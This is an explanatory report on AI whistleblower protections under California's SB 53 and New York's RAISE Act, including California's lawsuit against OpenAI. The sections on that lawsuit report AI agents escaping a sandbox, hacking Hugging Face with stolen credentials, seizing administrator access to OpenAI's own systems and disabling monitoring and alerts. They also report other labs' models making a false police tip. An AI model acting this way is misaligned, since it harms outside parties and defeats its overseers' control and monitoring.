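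*Labor Code section 1102.7*, as published by Public.Law, requires officials to keep a hotline caller's identity and information confidential during the initial review. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law. LawAI objects that nothing requires the outside channels to be confidential, but this overstates the problem for hotline calls.

### Notices, contracts and the anonymous channel

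Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights. It can display a notice at work and give equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or it can write to each covered employee at least once a year and make sure she acknowledges the letter. The letter may be more useful to employees, because the company has to decide whom the law covers in order to send it. An engineer who has signed an acknowledgement has good evidence if the company later argues that she wasn't covered.

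A frontier developer also cannot use a policy or contract to stop a covered employee from making the reports that SB 53 protects, or sign a contract that stops her from making reports under section 1102.5. If SB 53 had been in force in 2024, it would have barred OpenAI from using an exit agreement to keep a covered employee from going to the attorney general, but not from asking her to promise never to criticise the company in public.

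Large frontier developers must also run a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports from covered employees. The company must give the person who made the report a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. It must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The company may withhold a report from an officer or director accused in it, but the section does not require the company to do so.

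LawAI identifies several weaknesses in this channel. SB 53 does not define a reasonable process, so a company could assign the job to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company. The law also does not ban attempts to identify the whistleblower, who may be easy to identify if only a few dozen people can use the channel. An employee can use the channel if she acts in good faith, but she is protected against retaliation only if she has reasonable cause. Someone who reports an honest but poorly supported concern could therefore lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53.

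The ban on retaliation may also not protect employees who report to a human resources investigator or an outside hotline company. It covers reports to a superior or to another covered employee with authority to act, and these recipients may be neither. A court would probably be unsympathetic to an employer that set up a channel and then punished people for using it, but the employer could argue that the law's wording doesn't cover those reports.

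### Going to court

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it had legitimate, independent reasons to take the same action. The burden of proof is much the same in the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

She can also ask for a court order before the case is over, for example to get her job back. She need only show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and the court must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. Such an order may be the most valuable remedy for someone whose visa or unvested shares depend on her job, because damages could take years. The developer can still discipline her for unrelated conduct, and the two sides may well disagree about what counts as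 unrelated.

If an employee wins her case, the court can make the company pay her legal fees. Section 1107.1 does not mention back pay, reinstatement or damages, and Luskin expects further litigation over what a successful employee can recover. LawAI reads SB 53 as giving her the Labor Code's existing remedies, including a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. Whether she could get that penalty is uncertain, because it is for violations of section 1102.5, which does not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. By comparison, a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required safety document faces a penalty of up to $1 million.

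### Section 1102.5 and reports to a city

Section 1102.5 covers employees in every industry. The violations they can report include breaches of local rules, according to the text on Justia. An employer also cannot retaliate against an employee for refusing to take part in a violation, because it suspects she may report one, or because a relative of hers has reported one. The rule on relatives is useful in the San Francisco Bay Area where, as LawAI notes, couples often both work in AI. SB 53's own section has no equivalent rule.

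An employer that violates section 1102.5 may have to reinstate the employee and pay her lost wages, according to a notice from the California Department of Industrial Relations. The burden of proof also favours the employee. *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a guide by the law firm Seyfarth, explains that in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) the California Supreme Court rejected an older federal test that made these cases easier for employers to defend.

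Because a breach of SB 53 is a violation of law, any employee can now report that a frontier developer misled the public about catastrophic risk or failed to report a critical safety incident on time. The developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An employee of a large frontier developer can also report that the company is not following its own framework.

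Section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets, an exception that could matter a great deal at an AI company. SB 53's section has no such exception. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act is of limited help because its immunity from trade secrets lawsuits does not stop an employer from firing someone. An employee who relies on section 1102.5 therefore has good reason to describe what happened without handing over code or test results.

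The statute probably protects a report to a city department, since a department is a government agency in the ordinary sense. It should also protect an employee who testifies at a city council hearing, because it covers testimony at a public body's hearings. Protection for a private talk with a council member's aide is less certain, since section 1102.5, unlike New York's law, does not name the staff of elected local bodies.

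| Who reports | What she reports | Whom she can tell with protection | If she tells a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Danger from a catastrophic risk, no violation | Attorney general, federal authority, superior, or covered colleague with authority to act (section 1107.1) | No protection |
| Covered employee | Violation of SB 53 | All of the above, plus any government or law enforcement agency or public inquiry (sections 1107.1 and 1102.5) | Probable protection under section 1102.5 |
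| Other employee | Violation of SB 53 or another law | Any government or law enforcement agency, superior, colleague with authority to act, or public inquiry (section 1102.5) | Probable protection under section 1102.5 |
| Other employee | Danger, no violation | Nobody under either section | No protection |
| Contractor or outside evaluator | Danger or violation | Usually nobody under either section | Usually no protection |

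A city is a risky place to take the most serious kind of warning. Suppose a covered employee believes a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but her employer has broken no rule. She is protected if she tells the attorney general but not if she tells the city council. Telling both would only partly solve the problem, because the company could claim it fired her for talking to the council.

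### How the bill became narrower

The bill began with broader protections. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of the March 2025 draft, describes protections for all employees of developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model. They could report a "critical risk" of death or serious injury to more than 100 people. That casualty figure was twice the final law's, but the draft covered any cyberattack, including one a human directed, so the water-plant engineer might have qualified.

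Early drafts also covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Legislators weakened the bill on 29 August and again on 5 September. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, from the same outlet, a spokesman for the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, said the changes followed discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details.

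*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an 11 September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, attributes the narrowing of the bill's whistleblower protections to opponents' concerns. It notes that removing contractors ended protection for outside auditors and red-teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses).

Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, had objected that SB 53 "rewrites" whistleblower law for one industry when existing law was already enough. But section 1102.5 did not cover reports of dangers that broke no law, and the new protection was created to cover them. The groups' letter also claimed that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports of substantial dangers to public health, but that law covers reports of fraud and securities violations.

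Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise to the San Francisco Public Press. He argued that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against companies and expose trade secrets. This would be a good reason to limit disclosures to the press, but it is a weaker reason to exclude an auditor who wants to speak confidentially to the attorney general, since competitors would learn nothing from that conversation.

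Some contractors may still have a claim. LawAI suggests that those who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue in court that they are employees. Section 1102.5 also treats a "client employer" as an employer. In California labour law the term generally means a business that obtains workers through a labour contractor, so some agency staff may be able to sue the AI company where they work. An independent evaluation firm would find either argument much harder to make.

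### Is the danger standard too high?

LawAI calls the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries unprecedented, and notes that New York's whistleblower law can cover a danger to a single person. The threshold is even harder to meet because the deaths or injuries must come from a single incident. Deaths caused by a model giving hundreds of people fatal medical advice in separate conversations might never qualify.

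Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that supported an early draft, told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. This overstates the legal test, which requires reasonable cause to believe, not proof. A failed safety test and a credible estimate of the casualties could be enough, even if the disaster never came. But Rosenberg has a point about how the test will feel to employees, who must estimate the damage from an event that has never happened and risk their careers on a court finding that estimate reasonable.

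The exclusion for lawful federal activity could matter more as the military adopts AI. Luskin compares this to the atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful but still harmed people's health. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so the protection of an employee on a defence project may depend on a contract she cannot read.

Ganz and Koch make a different criticism in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. Companies must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, but Ganz and Koch read the law as not requiring them to report the specifics of a danger, or act on it, until it has caused harm. That leaves safety staff to judge the danger and report it at their own risk. Ganz and Koch cite a survey by Koch's organisation, AIWI, in which every respondent from a frontier company had little or no confidence that the government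 would understand and act on their concerns, but do not give the number of respondents.

They hope the state can shift some of this work back to companies, and argue that the Office of Emergency Services can specify what risk assessments must contain. The enacted text offers little support for this. It requires the office to set up a way for companies to submit summaries, but does not expressly let the office decide what goes into them, and companies can propose their own reporting schedule.

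Section 1102.5 is a better answer to part of the criticism, because an employee who can show that her employer ignored its own framework does not have to estimate casualties, whether or not she works on the safety team. Courts also have reason to read "covered employee" broadly, because SB 53 requires them to construe the Act liberally to achieve its purposes. Luskin adds that California's court-made rule against firings that violate public policy may help employees whom the statute leaves out. But none of this reliably protects an employee outside the safety team, or an outside evaluator, who reports a grave danger that breaks no law.

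Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update SB 53. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2026), a June 2026 copy of the definitions, lists only the original 2025 enactment. Any change the governor signed in autumn 2026 would normally take effect on 1 January 2027. By that date, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. SB 53 does not require the department to review who counts as a covered employee or what counts as a catastrophic risk.

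## California's attorney general: the hotline, the AI programme and the OpenAI lawsuit

Under SB 53, an employee who wants to tell the state about a danger has to go to the attorney general, Rob Bonta. His office runs California's whistleblower hotline, and only it can sue companies for the Act's penalties. In November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but the two laws he cited on the front of the complaint are much older than SB 53.

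### What happens to a call

Anyone can use the hotline. Section 1102.7 of the Labor Code, as Public.Law reproduces it, requires the attorney general to take calls from "persons" who know of possible violations of state or federal law, or of a company's breach of its fiduciary duties to shareholders, investors or employees. An outside evaluator can therefore call about an AI company, but California law usually won't protect her from retaliation by the company.

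A danger that involves no violation of the law falls outside that description. SB 53 closes this gap for covered employees, the staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, by letting them use the hotline for any report the Act protects. A salesperson with the same warning can call the hotline, but it is doubtful that the office has to do anything with her report.

The state's instructions are the same for every industry, and the California Department of Industrial Relations gives employees a single number, 1-800-952-5225. *Dropping a Dime in California*, a legal blog post from 2010, reports that a call to that number reached a recorded message encouraging employees to notify an appropriate government agency. The post is too old to show how the office handles calls now, but the law still sets no standard for who answers the phone or what they need to know about AI.

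Suppose the water-plant engineer from the earlier sections works for a large frontier developer whose published safety framework promised to delay the release. She calls the hotline to report that her managers broke the promise. The attorney general must refer her call to "the appropriate government authority". This is presumably another part of his own office, since only he can sue for a breach of SB 53. A complaint about unpaid wages would probably go to the state's labour officials instead. The hotline law sets no deadline for the referral and does not entitle her to learn the outcome, whereas European authorities normally have three months to give feedback.

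The duty to keep a call confidential during the initial review also applies to any agency that takes over the call. The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that this duty covers both the caller's name and her employer's. The employer's name can be almost as revealing, because only a few people at a large AI company may have seen a particular test. The duty does not clearly extend past the initial review, and once investigators ask the company about that test, the caller's managers may guess who she is.

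SB 53 allows the attorney general to forward a covered employee's report to another part of government, but he must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. That list does not include the risk of exposing the employee, although the Act mentions employee confidentiality in its rules for the office's annual report.

New York's attorney general has a separate form for AI employees, but California's does not appear to. California's consumer complaint form is meant for people with a grievance against a business. An employee who used it would still be protected from retaliation under SB 53, which covers information disclosed to the attorney general by any route. A covered employee's report should also still be exempt from the public records law. But the hotline's confidentiality rule covers only information disclosed "through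 the whistleblower hotline", so the phone is the safer way to make first contact. The employee could ask which unit will handle the report and how to send documents securely before she gives her name.

### The annual count of employee reports

Nobody outside the attorney general's office knows how many AI employees have contacted it. SB 53 requires the attorney general to send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the reports from covered employees that his office has reviewed.

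The first report is not due until 2027. The Act requires these reports "beginning January 1, 2027", whereas it requires the Department of Technology to finish its own first review "on or before" that date. The attorney general could therefore argue that issuing the first report at any time in 2027 would comply.

The report will probably understate how much employees tell the state. It does not have to count reports of SB 53 violations that employees outside the safety team make under the general whistleblower statute, or reports that the office has received but not reviewed. It must also leave out anything that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality or a developer's trade secrets. The state has only a handful of frontier developers, so even a statement like "two reports concerned the theft of model weights" might point to one company's security team. The total alone would still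 be useful. If it were zero after a year in which OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents dozens of times, legislators would have good reason to ask whether employees know about the hotline or trust it.

### Employee reports and company incident reports

Under SB 53, employees report to the attorney general, while companies report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. CEB's guide for lawyers wrongly tells developers to report incidents to the attorney general. The mistake is understandable, because he would have received those reports under an earlier version of the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

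| | Employee report | Company incident report |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends it | A covered employee | A frontier developer |
| Who receives it | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services |
| Subject | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A critical safety incident |
| Deadline | None | 15 days after discovery |
| Duty to review | None in SB 53, but the attorney general must refer hotline calls for review | The office must review it |
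| Annual summary | By the attorney general, from 2027 | By the Office of Emergency Services, from 2027 |

A developer's 24-hour warning of imminent danger goes to whichever authority suits the incident, such as a law enforcement agency. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office is required to review only the companies' reports. An employee who reports this way takes a risk, because only the general statute could protect her, and only if she is reporting a violation of law.

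The division makes enforcement harder. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 expressly lets the office pass incident reports to other state agencies, but that provision does not mention the risk summaries. The attorney general may therefore have an employee's allegation that a company played down a danger in a summary, but not the summary itself. He can demand it from the company if he knows it exists.

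### The AI programme

Bonta told Reuters in February 2026 that his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program". Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) gives no staff numbers or budget, and it is unclear whether hotline calls reach anyone in the programme. The state's complaint against OpenAI names eight lawyers besides Bonta, which gives a rough idea of how many people the office can put on one big AI case, but not of how many work in the programme or have a technical background.

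Most of Bonta's examples in the interview were about consumers and children. His office had sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter in January over sexualised images of real people made with its chatbot, Grok, and was still investigating. He also called it unacceptable for chatbots to have sexually explicit conversations with young people or tell them how to kill themselves. Lawyers in such cases can collect the evidence from the product itself. A report about an unreleased model's behaviour in testing is harder to check, and the office would probably need someone who can read the test logs.

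Bonta had a reason to watch OpenAI more closely than other developers. His office had helped oversee the company's restructuring in 2025, and state authorities told OpenAI that California had an "ongoing interest" in the safety of its products.

No statute requires the programme, so a future attorney general could shrink or end it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025), a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney would have required the attorney general to designate a team for AI law and policy, recruit or train people for it, and report to the Legislature every year from 2027. Two policy committees approved the bill with no votes against, but the appropriations committee held it on 29 August 2025. LegiScan's *CA SB69* (2025) lists no later action.

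### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, got out of OpenAI's research environment and attacked Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The agents ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI, they escaped from a sandbox, a testing environment that is supposed to be isolated, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI announced this on 21 July, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

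The state and OpenAI mainly dispute whether the company should have foreseen the attack. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it experiments with its models. It says OpenAI knew these models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computing resources. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

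No court has tested these allegations. But if the state is right about the early signs, OpenAI's staff may have had something to report before Hugging Face was attacked. Some later incidents would have been even harder for outsiders to discover. In one, according to the complaint, swarms of experimental agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. There was no outside victim to raise the alarm, and the only witnesses worked for OpenAI.

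### From investigation to lawsuit

Bonta announced a formal investigation in late summer and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says his office was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law.

During the investigation, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The state accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the office and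 had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

Even without handing over a document, an insider could have told the state what OpenAI called its internal incident reports, which team wrote them and where the company kept them. The state could then have made a precise demand, which is harder for a company to answer with blog posts.

The state sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, about seven weeks after the subpoena. In the announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The complaint's title page cites two laws.

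California's **Unfair Competition Law** bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Much of the state's case is about deception. OpenAI told customers and the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, which the state argues was misleading.

A public nuisance is, roughly, something that harms or endangers a considerable number of people at once, such as pollution. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets a public body or officer ask a court to end one. The state argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance because it endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's experiments. According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), the state fears that AI agents could interfere with power grids,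 hospital systems and financial institutions.

The nuisance claim is less conventional than the deception claim. Most of the harm the state fears has not happened, and a judge may doubt that a risk to unidentified computer users is enough to support the claim. The deception claim depends on what OpenAI knew about its testing environment when it made its promises. Internal messages and employees' testimony could settle what it knew.

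Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the conduct. Barmann reports that the suit also seeks damages, but the complaint's title does not list them.

Pusateri objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He has a point that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. Four days earlier, four non-profit groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the same Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists two incidents involving Anthropic's models: a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder, and access to Georgia's paywalled vote-count data. Other companies' loss of control over their models does not excuse OpenAI if it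 misled the public about its own, but it does suggest that employees elsewhere have incidents to report.

### Did employees' reports contribute?

The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees once in its opening paragraphs, where they warn of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". It presents this as something they "have noted", not as testimony to the state. The warning is about AI progress in general and does not mention the sandbox or the missed signs.

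The state also claims that an internal culture of growth and rapid development caused the attack, and that OpenAI did not follow its own policies. These sound like things an insider would know, but the state could have concluded them from OpenAI's published reports, the company's answers to the subpoenas or information from Hugging Face. There is no public evidence that a call to the hotline started the investigation or supplied any part of the case. This is only weak evidence that nobody called, because an office that promises confidentiality has good reason not to mention a caller in a public document.

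### Why SB 53 did not require a report

The complaint's title page and opening paragraphs do not mention SB 53, the state's main law on frontier AI safety. SB 53 could still play a role, since the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice. But the state had already concluded that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory incident report, as Pho (2026) found in September in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

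A company has to report only a critical safety incident. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody appears to have been hurt. Tampering with model weights must also cause death or bodily injury to count for company reports, though not under the Labor Code. Nothing published about the attack suggests damage on the scale of a catastrophic risk.

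The best argument that OpenAI did have to report is that its models deceived it, since that kind of incident counts even if nobody is hurt. Hundreds of agents carried out a cyberattack without supervision, which SB 53 lists as one way a catastrophe could happen. But escaping from a badly built sandbox is not necessarily deception. The Act also excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit, and OpenAI could say that it was testing the models' hacking skills. The state could answer that the test was not designed to make them deceive OpenAI.

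A later disclosure fits the definition better. In October, as Boone reports, OpenAI revealed that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. But the company would have to report this only if the agents had used deception and the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company makes that judgement first, and if it decides the incident doesn't qualify, the state may never learn of it.

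SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, blamed Governor Newsom's preference for a narrower law. He told Pho's outlet, Mission Local, that Newsom had made a mistake in 2024 by vetoing his earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. These included a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm. The attack on Hugging Face looks much closer to that definition, although OpenAI could still have disputed how much the risk had increased.

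SB 53 may still be relevant to the attack, because a developer can break its other duties under the Act without anyone getting hurt. The state accuses OpenAI of ignoring its own policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. If the policies were part of the published framework, or the statements concerned catastrophic risk, the same facts could support the Act's penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation, though a case can involve many violations.

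Bonta may have preferred the older laws because SB 53 provides for penalties but does not expressly let a court order a company to change how it tests its models. Under the older laws, he also does not have to prove that OpenAI's conduct concerned a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported the allegation, which OpenAI disputed. The Midas Project had to argue from published documents about what the framework meant, whereas an employee could have told the attorney general which safeguards were in place.

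She could also have reported the danger of the sandbox before July. SB 53 would have protected her call to the hotline if she was a covered employee and had reasonable cause to believe that the agents could escape and cause more than a billion dollars of damage in a single attack. This protection would have applied even though the attack that followed was too small for OpenAI to have to report.

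## New York's attorney general: the whistleblower portal, the AI unit and state law

On 17 September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked people who work at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices that could put New Yorkers at risk. Two months later she announced a unit to investigate such practices. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, does not protect employees who make these reports, because legislators dropped the section that would have protected them. Those employees have to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers every industry and is in several ways more generous than California's SB 53.

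### The September alert and the portal

The alert applies to any worker with relevant inside knowledge and doesn't mention a specific company or investigation, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*. James's office wants to hear about conduct in the development of AI products, including conduct that may violate state or federal law, so workers can report conduct before they are sure their employer has broken a law.

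The office has had an online whistleblower portal since 2019. The available descriptions of how it works date from the launch, so some details may have changed. Constantine Cannon's *New York Poised to Become One of Most Whistleblower-Friendly Places* covers the first three steps, and a client alert by another law firm, Lowenstein Sandler (2019), covers the last:

1. The whistleblower downloads Tor, a browser that hides where its user is connecting from.
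2. She goes to the portal's page on the attorney general's website, which directs her to a specific address.
3. She opens that address and fills in a form.
4. She receives a unique code, which she uses to refer to her complaint in later private messages with the office.

An investigator can use the code to ask an anonymous source which test failed, when it failed and who saw the results. The investigator may have no other way to reach her, so the source needs to keep the code and check for replies. If her employer later retaliates, the code may also help her prove that she made a report and when she made it.

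Tor hides a whistleblower's connection, but what she writes can still identify her. If only six people could open a test log, quoting it in a complaint narrows the search to those six. A company laptop may also record that she installed Tor, so using her own computer and internet connection would be safer.

The office says workers can file confidentially and anonymously. It does not appear to promise to investigate, reply by a deadline or tell workers the outcome. In 2019 it did not disclose whether it would track or publish any rise in complaints, as Lowenstein Sandler noted. California requires an annual count of employee reports, but the RAISE Act does not. Press coverage of the alert does not mention payment for reports, although a 2026 bill in the New York City Council would introduce it.

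Using the portal can be risky for workers outside New York. If an engineer in San Francisco used it and her employer fired her for it, she would probably have to rely on California law. California's general whistleblower statute should protect her if she reported lawbreaking, since James's office is a government agency. If she reported a catastrophic danger that broke no law, she would probably have no protection, because the "Attorney General" in SB 53 almost certainly means California's, so she would do better to call the California hotline.

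### The AI unit

James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, or ASSET, on 17 November 2026, the day after California sued OpenAI. The unit will focus on consumer privacy, cybersecurity, digital scams and online safety, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, develop policy proposals and give technical help to investigators elsewhere in the office.

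Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel for the office's Economic Justice Division, leads the AI unit. The unit sits within that division and will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026). The office was still hiring six weeks before the RAISE Act was due to take effect. Press reports give no headcount or budget, so it is hard to tell whether the unit will have anyone who can read a training log or judge whether a safety test was adequate.

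ASSET does not seem to have new legal powers of its own. It will use the attorney general's existing powers to demand documents and sue, and the powers the RAISE Act adds in January.

It is also unclear whether complaints from the portal go straight to ASSET. The portal is seven years older than the unit, and coverage of the unit mentions the portal only as something James had already encouraged AI workers to use. ASSET is the obvious recipient for a report about a frontier developer, so a worker could ask in her complaint that the office send it there.

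The unit's remit may be too wide for a small team. Besides frontier developers, it covers celebrity impersonations in investment scams, chatbots that fail to respond to suicidal users, AI-generated intimate images and, from June 2027, chatbot features that endanger children. These harms have victims who can complain, and there may be thousands of them. A report about an unreleased model will probably have no victim yet, so the unit could easily put it off. But a wide remit also gives the unit more laws to use when a whistleblower's report falls outside the RAISE Act.

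Most of the political opposition is to state regulation of AI in general. Examples are President Trump's 2025 executive order and the Great American AI Act, a proposal that would suspend state laws. James had earlier joined a bipartisan coalition against federal legislation that would have limited the states' safeguards. In announcing the unit, she said new technologies "should never come at the expense of New Yorkers' safety and privacy". If Congress suspended the RAISE Act, ASSET would lose its main new statute but could probably still use general laws on fraud and data security.

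Companies could also object to duplication. The RAISE Act and SB 53 use nearly the same definitions, so one incident can require two reports on different deadlines and lead to two lawsuits. The RAISE Act lets regulators accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, but it has no such provision for California's rule. The cost of a second incident report seems small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and a second office may catch something the first missed.

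### What James can enforce before January

The RAISE Act imposes no duties until 1 January 2027. A company that ignores its own safety framework in December 2026 does not break the Act unless it is still doing so in January. ASSET could therefore use a report made in December to decide where to look first.

In the meantime, James can enforce the SHIELD Act, which requires companies to protect New Yorkers' personal information with reasonable data-security practices. The law would be useful to an employee who knows that her company stores customers' passwords or payment details in a badly secured database, but much less useful to one who thinks a foreign government could steal the company's model weights, since weights are not customer records.

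The office also has wider civil powers over privacy, hacking, fraud and other illegal conduct. It says these can extend to violations of federal laws such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute against hacking. This is possible largely because section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general sue a business for repeated or persistent fraud or illegality, and violations of other laws can count as illegality. She can ask the court to stop the conduct and to award money.

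An employee might know that her company's agents have broken into another firm's servers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. The hacking law generally requires intentional access, and the company would reply that it never meant the agents to escape. A deception case might be easier. If the company has told customers that it tests its models in a secure environment, and the employee knows that the environment is not secure, James could bring a case much like California's against OpenAI.

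### What the RAISE Act adds

The enacted text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, follows SB 53 closely. It has the same computing threshold, the same $500 million revenue test for large frontier developers and the same figures for catastrophic risk. James, whose office helped draft the legislation, will be able to sue a large frontier developer that:

- fails to publish a required document or send it to the state
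- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about compliance with its safety framework
- fails to report a critical safety incident as required
- fails to follow its own framework

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026). Earlier versions allowed much larger penalties. In May 2025, Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* described a bill under which penalties for safety violations could reach 5 to 15 per cent of total computing costs, or $50 million to $150 million for a company that had spent $1 billion on computing. Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026) reproduces a later version, which allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

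Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The Act does not let employees or injured members of the public bring their own cases, so it matters more that employees' reports reach her office.

The Act has two gaps that an employee should know about. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the penalties apply only to large ones, so James would have to use her general powers against a smaller company that failed to report. The Act also covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A model that a company sells to New Yorkers clearly qualifies. An unreleased model that only staff in San Francisco use may not, although it probably would if colleagues in a New York office also ran it. An employee who reports an internal model should therefore mention any use of it in New York.

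### Where companies send their reports

Companies send their incident reports to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) rather than to James. DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers in the state. Governor Kathy Hochul had announced plans for the office by February 2026 (National Law Review, *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda*, 2026) but did not announce its first full-time hire until 21 September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). DIGIT opened registration for large frontier developers on 10 November, and they must register by 1 January (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

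DIGIT must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have registered, which should help whistleblowers check whether the Act's main duties apply to their employer. In California, they may have to work this out from the company's computing power and revenue.

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. California allows 15 days. Both states require developers to report imminent dangers within 24 hours.

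| | ASSET | DIGIT |
|---|---|---|
| Part of | Attorney general's office | Department of Financial Services |
| Main work on frontier AI | Investigates companies and enforces the RAISE Act | Registers large developers and receives incident reports |
| How an employee can reach it | Whistleblower portal, though the office may send the report to another team | The mechanism for public reports of critical safety incidents |
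| Duty to review her report | None in the RAISE Act | None; it "may review" reports from the public |
| Penalties under the Act | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million, through a court | $1,000 a day for a missing or false registration |

New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the section of the Act on incidents, sets out the mechanism for public reports. A report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it involved internal use of a model. Most whistleblowers will be better off using the attorney general's portal, because little of what they know about will qualify as a critical safety incident.

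New York uses almost the same definition as California, so OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would probably not have qualified in New York either. DIGIT may be able to narrow this gap, since the Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements. Hochul has also said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler.

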